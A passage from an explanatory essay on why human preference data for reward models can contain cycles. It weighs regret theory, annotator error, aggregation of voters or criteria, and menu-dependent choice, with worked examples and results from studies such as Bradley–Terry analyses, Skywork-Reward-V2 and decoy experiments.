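| **A first time** | 65 | 10 |
| **B first time** | 10 | 15 |

Each time, 75% choose A, and 20% change their answer. Suppose that a fraction p of people truly prefer A, and that everyone errs independently with probability e. Whichever option people prefer, they change their answer only if they err exactly once, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.20, which gives e ≈ 0.113.

The equation has a second solution, 0.887, but that would mean people usually report the opposite of what they prefer. The choices of A come from people who prefer A and answer correctly and from people who prefer B and err:

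0.75 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which gives p ≈ 0.823.

So about 18% of people truly prefer B, although B gets 25% of the answers. The data also rule out the simpler explanation that everyone prefers A and errs a quarter of the time, because then only about 6 people in 100 would choose B twice, and 15 did.

The estimate is less certain if people who prefer A and people who prefer B can err at different rates. The model then fits the table perfectly for any p from about 0.65 to 0.85. At the lower end, those who prefer A err 3% of the time and those who prefer B err 35% of the time.

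A cycle is stronger evidence of intransitive preferences if the same person repeats it. Someone with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate on each of three choices gives a cycle about 9% of the time, but gives the same cycle twice only 0.7% of the time. In one set of lotteries that Birnbaum and Schmidt tested, 9 of 127 students gave a cycle the first time they answered the three questions, and only two repeated it later in the session. Birnbaum's 2023 experiment used gambles that had produced cycles in earlier studies. Among 220 students, the model's estimate of true intransitivity was about 3%, which was statistically significant but, in Birnbaum's opinion, too small to build a general theory on. Another 40 students, who answered too inconsistently for the main analysis, had estimated error rates of 37% to 39% but showed no sign of systematic cycles.

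These results support the error view for most people, but not all. In the 2021 study, 22 people answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions, and seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time. Birnbaum suggests that such behaviour may develop only after many sessions, in which case the shorter experiment would have missed it. Fourteen of the 22 also seemed to change their true preferences over time, and their answers were not independent, although the statistical test of the triangle inequality assumes that they are.

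"True" here means only that a preference is stable. The 2023 experiment included a choice between a sure $8 and a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8 with equal probability. The gamble can never pay less than $8, yet the model's estimate was that 18% of the students truly preferred the sure $8. Birnbaum thinks they looked for the safe option without comparing the prizes, and would not insist on their choice if someone pointed out that the gamble could not pay less. The true-and-error model can therefore remove slips from the data, but not consistent mistakes.

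### Treating contradictory labels as noise

Bradley–Terry reward models rest on a similar view of annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every response has a single true score, each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias, and the annotator picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the biases for two responses follows the logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, any disagreement between annotators is due to error in judging the same true scores.

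Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to identify the better response, not get the probabilities right. Any increasing transformation of the true score identifies it equally well. This is a good defence of scalar scores when a developer generates several responses and keeps the best, but a weaker one for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order.

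A Bradley–Terry fit can even get the order wrong if error rates differ between pairs. Suppose every annotator truly ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, but X is hard to compare with the other two. Annotators pick X over each of them only 60% of the time, while they pick Y over Z 90% of the time. If all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, which is 60% for X, 65% for Y and 25% for Z, so the reward model puts Y first although every annotator prefers X.

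Developers can also try to remove errors before they fit the scores. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. They accept that human preferences are often intransitive, and describe the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for a noisy and partly cyclic set of comparisons. They say cycles tend to come from near-ties, from subjective tasks with several good answers, and from groups of annotators who want different things.

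In the first stage of their method, human annotators check a small set of comparisons against written guidelines, and language models label more comparisons using the human-checked ones as examples. The researchers train a reward model on the results, find the comparisons it gets wrong, and collect labels for similar ones. The second stage is automatic. One of its filters keeps a label only if it agrees with a reward model trained on the human-checked data and with either the best first-stage reward model or a group of language-model judges. For one experimental model, the researchers also reversed discarded labels and trained on them.

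There is good evidence that this removes many errors. On an early version of the dataset, eight rounds of adding uncurated data left the average benchmark score at about 72, while filtered data brought it to 79 and filtered data with reversed labels to 83. People who checked a random sample of the labels that the second-stage filter had reversed agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. If the original labels had recorded the reasonable preferences of a large minority, the people checking them should have sided with them more often.

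The evidence is much weaker for genuine human disagreement. Liu and colleagues reserved all the originally human-labelled comparisons for the first stage, so they built the second-stage filter to correct machine-made labels. In the first stage, annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they could not decide. They also followed set criteria for each comparison instead of giving their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority views and that some of the discarded comparisons may have been neither wrong nor useless.

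The filter also does not distinguish real cycles from mistaken ones. Labels that all agree with one set of scores cannot form a cycle, so requiring agreement with a scalar reward model breaks every cycle, whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same curated data to train models that allow intransitive preferences. But to the extent that this filter shaped the data, such a model would have few cycles left to learn. To show that their method resolves conflicts, they report how often labels agree with human judgments, but not how many cycles there were before and after.

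Researchers could separate error from disagreement only if each annotator judged the same comparison more than once. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if they all had the same preferences and each erred 16% of the time, or if they never erred but split 84 to 16 on every comparison. Annotators who saw a comparison again would contradict their earlier answer 27% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

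## The view that cycles come from combining people or criteria

Three people can each rank the same responses consistently and without mistakes, yet still produce a cycle when someone pools their votes. One person who compares responses on several criteria can produce a cycle in the same way. On this view, combining people's votes or criteria causes the cycle, so a developer who searches the data for careless annotators or bad labels may find none.

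### The three-state table as a vote

The table that produced a cycle under regret theory also produces this one. Each column now stands for a person instead of a state, and each number is the value that person puts on the option.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to A, persons 2 and 3 prefer A to C, and persons 1 and 3 prefer C to B. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle. It runs in the opposite direction to the cycle of a regret-averse person, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

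The cycle changes direction because a vote ignores how strongly people feel. In the notation of regret theory, a vote replaces Q(d) with +1 for every gain and −1 for every loss, which is an extreme case of the flattening curves that reverse the cycle. If people reported their valuations and a developer added them up, each option would total 6 and all three would tie.

The triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to repeated choices also applies to choices by different people. If everyone is transitive and nobody errs, the three majorities in a cycle cannot average more than two-thirds. If all three were 80%, at least 40% of people would have given cyclic answers.

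In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May applied the argument to a single person. He held that utility theory cannot describe many individuals' actual preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. Suppose the three columns are accuracy, clarity and tone, and an annotator picks whichever response is better on more of them. That annotator prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, as the three voters did.

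Having several criteria does not by itself produce a cycle, because a weighted sum of marks is still a single score. A cycle requires the annotator to compare the responses one criterion at a time and to weigh the gaps out of proportion to their size. Counting how many criteria each response wins does this, and so does the rule Tversky expected his students to follow, which was to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. The formula is the same as the regret rule, with criteria in place of states and importance in place of probability. An annotator who lets one glaring error outweigh two slight advantages would therefore cycle in the regret-averse direction without feeling any regret.

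The states of a lottery can also serve as criteria. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries so that a person's choices would form a cycle if they always chose the lottery more likely to pay more from each pair. The participants' choices appear to conflict with transitive theories of utility, but they do not fit that rule either.

### When no reward model can follow the majority

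*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) works out when a reward model can represent the majority preferences of a group. It requires only that whenever more than half the annotators prefer one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. The gap between the scores can be any size, and the paper does not assume a logistic curve. If no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

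A cycle rules out such scores. Conversely, if there is no cycle, one response must beat all the others. Otherwise every response would be beaten by some other response, and we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We can therefore give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

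Checking triples is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle of three. If D beats B, then B, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way.

The theorem is only about order. The absence of majority cycles guarantees weak stochastic transitivity but no stronger condition, so finding no cycles does not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits.

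### How likely is a majority cycle?

Liu and colleagues begin with an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture, in which each annotator independently ranks the responses and every ranking is equally likely. If there are three annotators and three responses, and the first annotator's ranking is XYZ, a cycle occurs only when the other two annotators' rankings are YZX and ZXY, in either order. These are 2 of the 36 possible combinations for those two annotators, so the chance of a cycle is 1/18.

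The proof divides the n responses into ⌊n/3⌋ separate triples. When all rankings are equally likely, an annotator's order within one triple is independent of the order within another, so the chance that none of these triples contains a cycle is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋.

| Responses | Separate triples | Chance of some cycle is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 16% |
| 30 | 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 33 | 85% |
| 300 | 100 | 99.7% |

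The true chances of a cycle are higher, because the proof ignores overlapping triples. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which 4.7 are cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues show that with three or more annotators, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. With four annotators, a majority takes three votes, which is too many for three responses to form a cycle, so the proof is adjusted slightly to divide the responses into groups of four.

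Real responses differ in quality, and the second theorem allows for this with the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from first place down, drawing each from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of at least one cycle still approaches one. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences.

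That conclusion is too strong, even if the Luce model is right. Under the model, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. The population the annotators come from therefore has no majority cycles, and a Bradley–Terry reward model describes its pairwise preferences exactly. The cycles appear because the theorem fixes the size of the panel while the number of responses grows, so chance reverses some close majorities. These cycles matter to a developer who wants to satisfy those particular annotators, but they are sampling error if the panel is a sample of future users.

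A shared sense of quality also makes the cycles much rarer. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the chance that three annotators form a cycle falls from 5.6% to 1.1%. With 101 annotators, it is below one in 100,000. The proof's guarantee weakens even faster. For three annotators, guaranteeing a 50% chance of a cycle takes about 450 responses when all the weights are equal, and about 450 million when they may differ by a factor of ten. These figures come from the proof's lower bound, and the actual chance rises sooner, but they show that a result for infinitely many responses need not apply to a practical number of them.

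The existence of a cycle also does not show how much it affects a reward model's accuracy. One cyclic triple among 300 responses satisfies the theorem, but a reward model could still rank nearly every other pair correctly.

The remaining assumption is that an annotator's order within one triple is unrelated to their order within another. Real tastes have more structure, which can prevent cycles or create them. Suppose responses differ only in length and each annotator prefers whichever is closest to their own ideal length. Given a short, a medium and a long response, nobody ranks the medium one last. If a majority prefers the short response to the medium one, those same people also prefer it to the long one, so it beats both and there is no cycle. The same holds if a majority prefers the long response to the medium one. If neither beats the medium response, there is again no cycle. But three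 equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will produce a cycle however many annotators a developer hires. Only annotation data can show which kind of disagreement is more common.

### What pooled comparisons hide

Even a clear cycle in pooled data does not show what caused it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. These figures could come from three equal groups that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, or from a population in which everybody has the same cyclic preference and errs a third of the time. If each annotator answers only one question, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. But if each annotator answers all three, nobody in the first population gives a cycle, while in the second about 30% give this cycle and 4% give its reverse.

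Opposed groups can also cancel out, so that the choice frequencies don't reveal them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, suppose that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that half the annotators have exactly the opposite weights to the other half. One half might want longer answers as much as the other half wants shorter ones. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. The same problem arises in any population that includes two equal and opposite groups, because replacing them with a different opposite pair would not change any of the frequencies.

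*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that anonymous comparisons also cannot reveal the average reward across a population. Suppose 70% of annotators favour A by a score gap of 1 and 30% favour B by a gap of 5. Annotators choose A 51% of the time, but the average score gap favours B by 0.8. A population of identical annotators who barely favoured A would give the same 51%. An annotator's probability of choosing B cannot exceed 100%, so the data don't capture most of the strength of a very strong preference.

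Stronger assumptions make some of this information recoverable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that if the population contains exactly two types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, pairwise frequencies determine both types in all but a vanishingly small share of possible cases. Zhao and Xia constructed one such exception in 2019, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026). But a developer rarely knows that there are exactly two types, or that each follows a Bradley–Terry model.

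Collecting different data is safer. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish three reasons why annotators might split evenly on a comparison. Every annotator may be choosing at random each time, half may firmly prefer each response, or everyone may find the two equal or impossible to compare and pick one only because they have to. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same annotators again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, which is the rate at which two annotators contradict each other minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data, and they treat each comparison separately, so their method does not show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer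 B to C.

Comparing responses in pairs can't always distinguish annotators who disagree from annotators who are indifferent, so annotators must consider at least three responses. Suppose half the annotators score a long, a medium and a short answer 2, 1 and 0, and the other half score them 0, 1 and 2. The annotators split evenly on every pair. But when asked for the best of the three, 38% choose the long answer, 24% the medium and 38% the short, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier result from econometrics to show that one such choice per annotator is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, given enough annotators and enough variety in the responses. Their training method also records which annotator gave which answers. It estimates each annotator's chance of belonging to each type, trains a separate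 language model for each type, weighting each annotator's answers by those chances, and then repeats both steps.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result when annotators' utilities are normally distributed and can be correlated across responses. Pairwise choices cannot recover these correlations, but choices of the best of three can. If Y beats Z, either Y is the best of the three or X is above them both. The chance of the full ranking XYZ is therefore the chance that Y beats Z minus the chance that Y is best. Halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies the sample size their guarantee requires by about 17 million, though the amount of data actually needed may be far smaller.

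Both results assume that adding a third response doesn't change people's opinions of the first two. If a medium-length answer becomes more attractive because it falls between two extremes, more annotators will choose it, and a developer could miss the two opposed groups.

### Several orderings inside one language model

A single judge can also have several rankings, like the advisor whose favourite meeting place depended on the day's classroom. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that this explains language models' own cycles. Seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compared every pair from sets of 50 items. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS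 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one set of scores with random noise could account for the choices. They measured how far the choice frequencies violated strong stochastic transitivity, and in nearly every combination of model and task the violations were too large for such a model to explain. Significant violations remained even when they held order and wording fixed. But strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any cycle, and also when a judge has one ranking but unequal error rates. The test is therefore evidence against a single scale with uniform noise, but not necessarily against a single ranking.

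Their alternative gives a model up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each answer, the model either guesses, with some probability, or draws one set at random and uses it to choose. The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases this mixture predicted them at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

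Several orderings do not explain all the inconsistency. In about a third of the combinations, the fit found effectively one ordering, even though the transitivity violations were significant there too. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for instance, had a single ordering for the moral dilemmas, one that favored sparing children and pregnant women. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of 4.9 orderings on the same task. The maximum was five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like extra orderings and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they found. Testing the triangle inequality would be a more direct check, since every mixture of Bradley–Terry models must satisfy it.

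They fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's ordering, while another, with 26%, spared doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. A single score would average these two positions. The extra orderings are harder to defend as values when the question has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A developer who kept every ordering for the sake of pluralism would also keep these mistakes.

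## The view that a comparison depends on the other options offered

The fourth view is that people often have no settled preference between A and B, but form one when asked, and the other options on offer affect which one they form. Regret, errors and the pooling of votes or criteria can each explain a cycle without reference to any option outside the pair. On the fourth view, cycles are only one possible result, because someone's pairwise choices can be transitive and still change when a third option appears.

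### What a fixed preference would require

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the rest of the menu makes no difference to the relative popularity of two options. As Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, define it, any two menus M and N that both contain x and y must satisfy

P(x from M) / P(y from M) = P(x from N) / P(y from N).

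Luce's model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here is a condition on choices from a menu. Voting theorists use the same name for a condition on group rankings. Regularity is weaker, requiring only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates the difference between IIA and regularity with three one-word messages: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of a population chooses "dog" over "cat". Adding "feline" should not reduce the share of "dog", because "feline" is nearly the same message as "cat". The shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the ratio of "dog" to "cat" doubles. This similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, violates IIA but not regularity.

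Everyone in that example could have a fixed ranking, with half preferring dogs and half preferring cats. Regularity is therefore the more telling test. If someone with a fixed ranking puts x first on a large menu, they also put it first on any smaller menu that includes it, so adding options cannot make x more popular in any mixture of such people. Errors cannot make x more popular either, unless they depend on the menu.

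### The decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to break regularity. They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One question offered these beers:

| Brand | Price per six-pack | Quality rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| I | $1.80 | 50 |
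| II | $2.60 | 70 |
| III | $3.00 | 70 |

Brand III is a decoy because it is plainly worse than II, which has the same quality at a lower price, but not plainly worse than I. Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, yet adding one raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points on average, which is known as the attraction effect. The share rose in 18 of 24 cases, and one car's share went from 44% to 66%.

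Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. Brand III widens the price range from $0.80 to $1.20, which may make brand I's 80-cent advantage look smaller. Decoys that widened the range this way were the most effective, adding 13 points, but those that widened it further did no better, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that people compare the options in pairs, as in a small tournament, and the dominating option easily beats the decoy.

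The 9.2-point figure comes from comparing different groups of students. When 93 of them answered again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect on individuals was smaller. They had chosen the favoured option 56% of the time with a decoy present, and chose it 53% of the time without one. Among the 109 choices that switched between the two main options, 69 went in the predicted direction and 40 went against it. Huber and colleagues suspected that students had repeated their earlier answers.

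The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is the tendency to favour an option that lies between two extremes. It need not have the same cause as the attraction effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule in which people divide their attention among attributes and credit each option for its rank on each one. They prove that the rule can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

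Later consumer researchers questioned the practical importance of the attraction effect, reporting that it typically fails to appear when people taste a drink or when a photograph instead of a number conveys the quality of a hotel room. An annotator reading two answers is more like the taster than like a student with a table of ratings. The beer results are therefore weak grounds for expecting decoy effects in annotation, although an annotator could easily notice that one response is a copy of another with a mistake added.

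### Regret with three options

Someone choosing between two options can regret rejecting only one. With three or more, a theory of regret needs a rule for which rejected options count. Caspar Chorus, a transport researcher, first assumed that only the best rejected option counts. His *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization* (2010) instead adds up the regret from all the rejected options. The model also replaces uncertain states with known attributes, such as the cost and duration of a journey. A person regrets choosing x to the extent that other options beat it on particular attributes.

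Let a_m(x) be the value of option x on attribute m, already multiplied by the attribute's importance. The regret attached to x is

R(x) = Σ_(y≠x) Σ_m ln(1 + e^(a_m(y) − a_m(x))),

and the probability of choosing x is e^(−R(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole menu. The function ln(1 + e^z) is a smooth way of counting losses and ignoring wins. If a rival is better by 4 on an attribute, it adds 4.02 to the regret; if the rival is worse by 4, it adds 0.02.

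With only two options, the asymmetry vanishes. Write z_m for x's advantage over y on attribute m. The log-odds of choosing x are

R(y) − R(x) = Σ_m [ln(1 + e^(z_m)) − ln(1 + e^(−z_m))].

Because 1 + e^z = e^z(1 + e^(−z)), each bracket equals z_m. The log-odds are therefore the sum of x's advantages. This sum is the difference between the two options' scores, where an option's score is the total of its attribute values. People who follow this rule feel regret in every comparison, but their pairwise choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

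Suppose response A is worth 4 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, B is worth 0 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and C is worth 1.8 for each. Their total scores are 4, 4 and 3.6.

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | |
| A and C | 60% | | 40% |
| B and C | | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 19% | 19% | 62% |

C loses both of its pairwise comparisons but wins easily when all three options are available. This happens because A trails B by 4 on clarity, while C never trails either rival by more than 2.2 on anything. The total regret is 6.09 for A and 4.92 for C, so C is chosen more than three times as often as A. Adding B to the menu of A and C raises C's share from 40% to 62%, so the model violates regularity as well as IIA. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pairs would reproduce all three pairwise percentages and rank C last, and no further pairwise data could reveal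 the problem.

Chorus gives a milder example, in which the options are worth (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). Choices between any two split evenly, but when all three are offered, the middle option gets 37% of the choices instead of a third. This pull towards the middle could cancel the opposite pattern produced by two groups with opposed tastes, so even choices among all three would look like indifference.

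There is little evidence that regret of this kind governs many real choices. Chorus compared the regret model with the ordinary Luce model on four sets of travel choices, and the regret model fitted three of them slightly better. In the set where it most improved predictions of held-out choices, it gave the option people chose an average probability of 56.4%, against 55.8% for the Luce model. None of the data came from a study designed to distinguish the two models.

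*A Generalized Random Regret Minimization Model* (Chorus, 2013) replaces the 1 in ln(1 + e^z) with a number between 0 and 1. When this number is 0, the logarithm reduces to z, and the model makes the same predictions as Luce's on menus of any size. On 3,897 choices among three commuting routes, the Luce model fitted slightly better than the full regret model. When the number could differ by attribute, people seemed to evaluate cost by regret and travel time by ordinary utility, but the overall improvement in fit was not statistically significant. However, *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice research* (Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker, 2014) reviews 43 published comparisons and reports that regret models and regret-utility hybrids tended to outperform models based on utility alone.

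### Where menus enter reward modelling

When developers split a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's did, the training loss treats a pair from a nine-way ranking the same as a pair judged on its own, even though the annotator saw seven other responses while comparing those two.

This matters more for some effects than for others. Splitting a full ranking into pairs removes the similarity effect in the "dog" and "cat" example. Half the annotators rank "dog" first and half rank it last, so "dog" and "cat" each win half of their comparisons and get equal scores. If annotators only pick the best of the three, the fitted score of "dog" exceeds that of "cat" by ln 2 (0.69), only because "cat" had a near-duplicate.

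Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't remove the effect of regret. If the regrets in the three-response example determine the whole ranking, C ranks above A 76% of the time, but annotators who see only A and C prefer C 40% of the time. A developer who combined the two kinds of data would be averaging contradictory answers to what looks like the same question. Collecting more rankings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the contradiction, because each pair of responses would always appear in the same menu.

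An experimenter could test menu dependence directly by showing annotators the same two responses alongside different third responses and checking whether their preference between the two changes. A search found no such experiment with human annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues from older psychology research that annotators may construct preferences on the spot, particularly in ambiguous or value-laden tasks. This argument makes menu dependence plausible but does not measure it.

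Researchers have run tests of this kind on AI systems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) checks whether language models used as judges reverse their ranking of two responses when a third response is replaced with a different one. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list. The tasks were to identify the topic of a news story or the purpose of a customer's message.

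Adding one option typically shifted the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52, after allowing for random variation between runs. An option resembling the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the similarity effect, the opposite of the attraction effect. The top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases for most added options, and in 15% when the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

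Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, much as a reward model scores each response alone. This almost eliminated the dependence on the menu, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Seeing the alternatives evidently helped the model find the right answer. When a question has a correct answer, human annotators may benefit in the same way, and their judgments could be better for depending on the menu.

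### Models that include the other options

The simplest way to represent context is to let every option raise or lower the appeal of every other. In the model of Seshadri and colleagues, u(x, z) is the effect on x of having z on the menu, and the probability of choosing x is proportional to

exp(Σ_(z≠x) u(x, z)).

Chorus's model is a special case in which u(x, z) is minus the regret that z causes someone who chooses x. For nine responses, the general model has 71 free parameters, compared with 8 for Luce's. When only x and y are offered, the log-odds of x over y are u(x, y) − u(y, x), which can be any skew-symmetric function, so the model also allows cycles.

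Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size, such as all pairs or all triples, can never determine these effects. If people choose a, b and c from the full menu with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the model is consistent with any pairwise percentages. Observing every menu of two different sizes is enough, provided at least one of those sizes is larger than a pair and smaller than the full set. For six responses, this could mean all 15 pairs and all 20 triples.

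In survey data on how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to work and to shops, a statistical test strongly rejected IIA. Different tastes among travellers could by themselves explain the rejection, but the model also predicted held-out choices from the survey better than mixtures of several Luce models did.

Effects between named options are of little use for reward models, which must score new responses. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) instead attaches the effects to features. In its example, a diner choosing between expensive restaurants cares more about the wine and less about quick service than a diner choosing between cheap ones. The feature weights are θ + A·x̄, where θ contains the base weights, x̄ is the average of the features over the options offered, and the matrix A determines how much each average changes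 each weight. With d features, the model has d² + d parameters, regardless of the number of options.

Pairwise data can also fail to distinguish this model from an ordinary reward model. If A is symmetric, so that price affects the weight on wine as much as wine affects the weight on price, the log-odds for a pair reduce to a difference between two scores of the form θ·x + ½ x·Ax. An ordinary reward model with a quadratic scoring function would then fit just as well, and the two models make different predictions only when a third option changes the average. In the restaurant example, A is not symmetric because price affects the other weights but the other features don't affect the weight on price, so the pairwise choices can form cycles.

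In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to learn an option's value as the sum of a base value, a first-order effect from each other option, a second-order effect from each pair of other options, and so on. A dominated decoy that makes an option more attractive has a positive first-order effect on it, and a similar rival has a negative one. They treat the compromise effect as second-order because an option is in the middle only when there are two extremes, although a sum of first-order effects can also produce it, as in Chorus's model.

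| Average loss on held-out choices (lower is better) | Ordinary Luce-type model | Best network that ignores the menu | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| London travel | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2.624 | 2.576 | 2.526 |

For travel, most of the improvement came from using the features more flexibly, and context added a smaller amount. For hotels, context accounted for about half of the improvement. The travel dataset has 81,086 observations and the hotel dataset has 275,609, with up to 38 options per hotel menu. Zhang and colleagues mention language model alignment as an application but did not test the method on annotation data. Such data would need varied menus to separate the effect of one response on another, preferably with some responses repeated alongside different alternatives.

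### If people only ever face pairs

Effects that appear only on larger menus are harmless if people only ever see pairs. IIA and regularity do not restrict a set of pairwise choices. In the example with A, B and C, the scores 4, 4 and 3.6 fully describe how people choose between any two of the responses. A context-dependent model would need more data to estimate effects that never influence a choice.

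The reply is weaker when the annotations come from longer rankings, or when a product shows users several drafts at once. It also assumes that a pair is the relevant menu. The pairwise data favour A or B over C, and the choice among three favours C, but most users of an assistant see a single answer, so neither menu matches their situation.

Which judgment a developer should prefer depends on why the third response made a difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes variation that comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently from variation that tracks features a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation. Suppose B includes a fact that exposes an error in A. An annotator who has seen B then has good reason to rate A lower, even in a later comparison without B, and an ordinary score can record that lower rating. If B only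 makes A's lack of clarity easier to notice, the annotator has learned nothing new about A, and the lower rating may not last in comparisons without B.

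## Do people choose in the cycles regret theory predicts?

Regret theory predicts the direction of a person's cycles, so experimenters can test it by counting cycles in each direction. In the 1990s, the counts strongly supported the theory. Later researchers asked each question twice or tailored the lotteries to each participant, and most of them found fewer cycles and no dominant direction. However, a few recent results are hard to explain as error.

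### Counting cycles in each direction

Before 1991 the main evidence for regret cycles was preference reversal, the mismatch between the bets people choose and the prices they put on them. That evidence was ambiguous. People may think differently when they set a price than when they choose, and the usual way of eliciting prices only rewards honest answers from people who obey the independence axiom. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, did without prices. They asked 200 people to choose between lotteries two at a time, including these three:

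| Lottery | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–70 | Tickets 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| B | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| C | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Each participant held a sealed envelope with one of the 100 tickets inside. After the last question a die picked one choice to play for real money, and the ticket settled the payoff. If utility equals payoff and the regret function is the cubic, the comparisons come out like this:

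| Comparison | Gaps by column | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | −2.5, 4.5, −2 | 18.7 |
| C over B | −2.5, −2.5, 4 | 8.3 |
| A over C | 5, −2, −2 | 45.2 |

With other utilities or a gentler curve, regret theory allows any transitive ranking of the three lotteries. It never allows the opposite cycle. On tickets 1 to 40, the advantages of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to

Ψ(10, 7.5) + Ψ(7.5, 5) − Ψ(10, 5),

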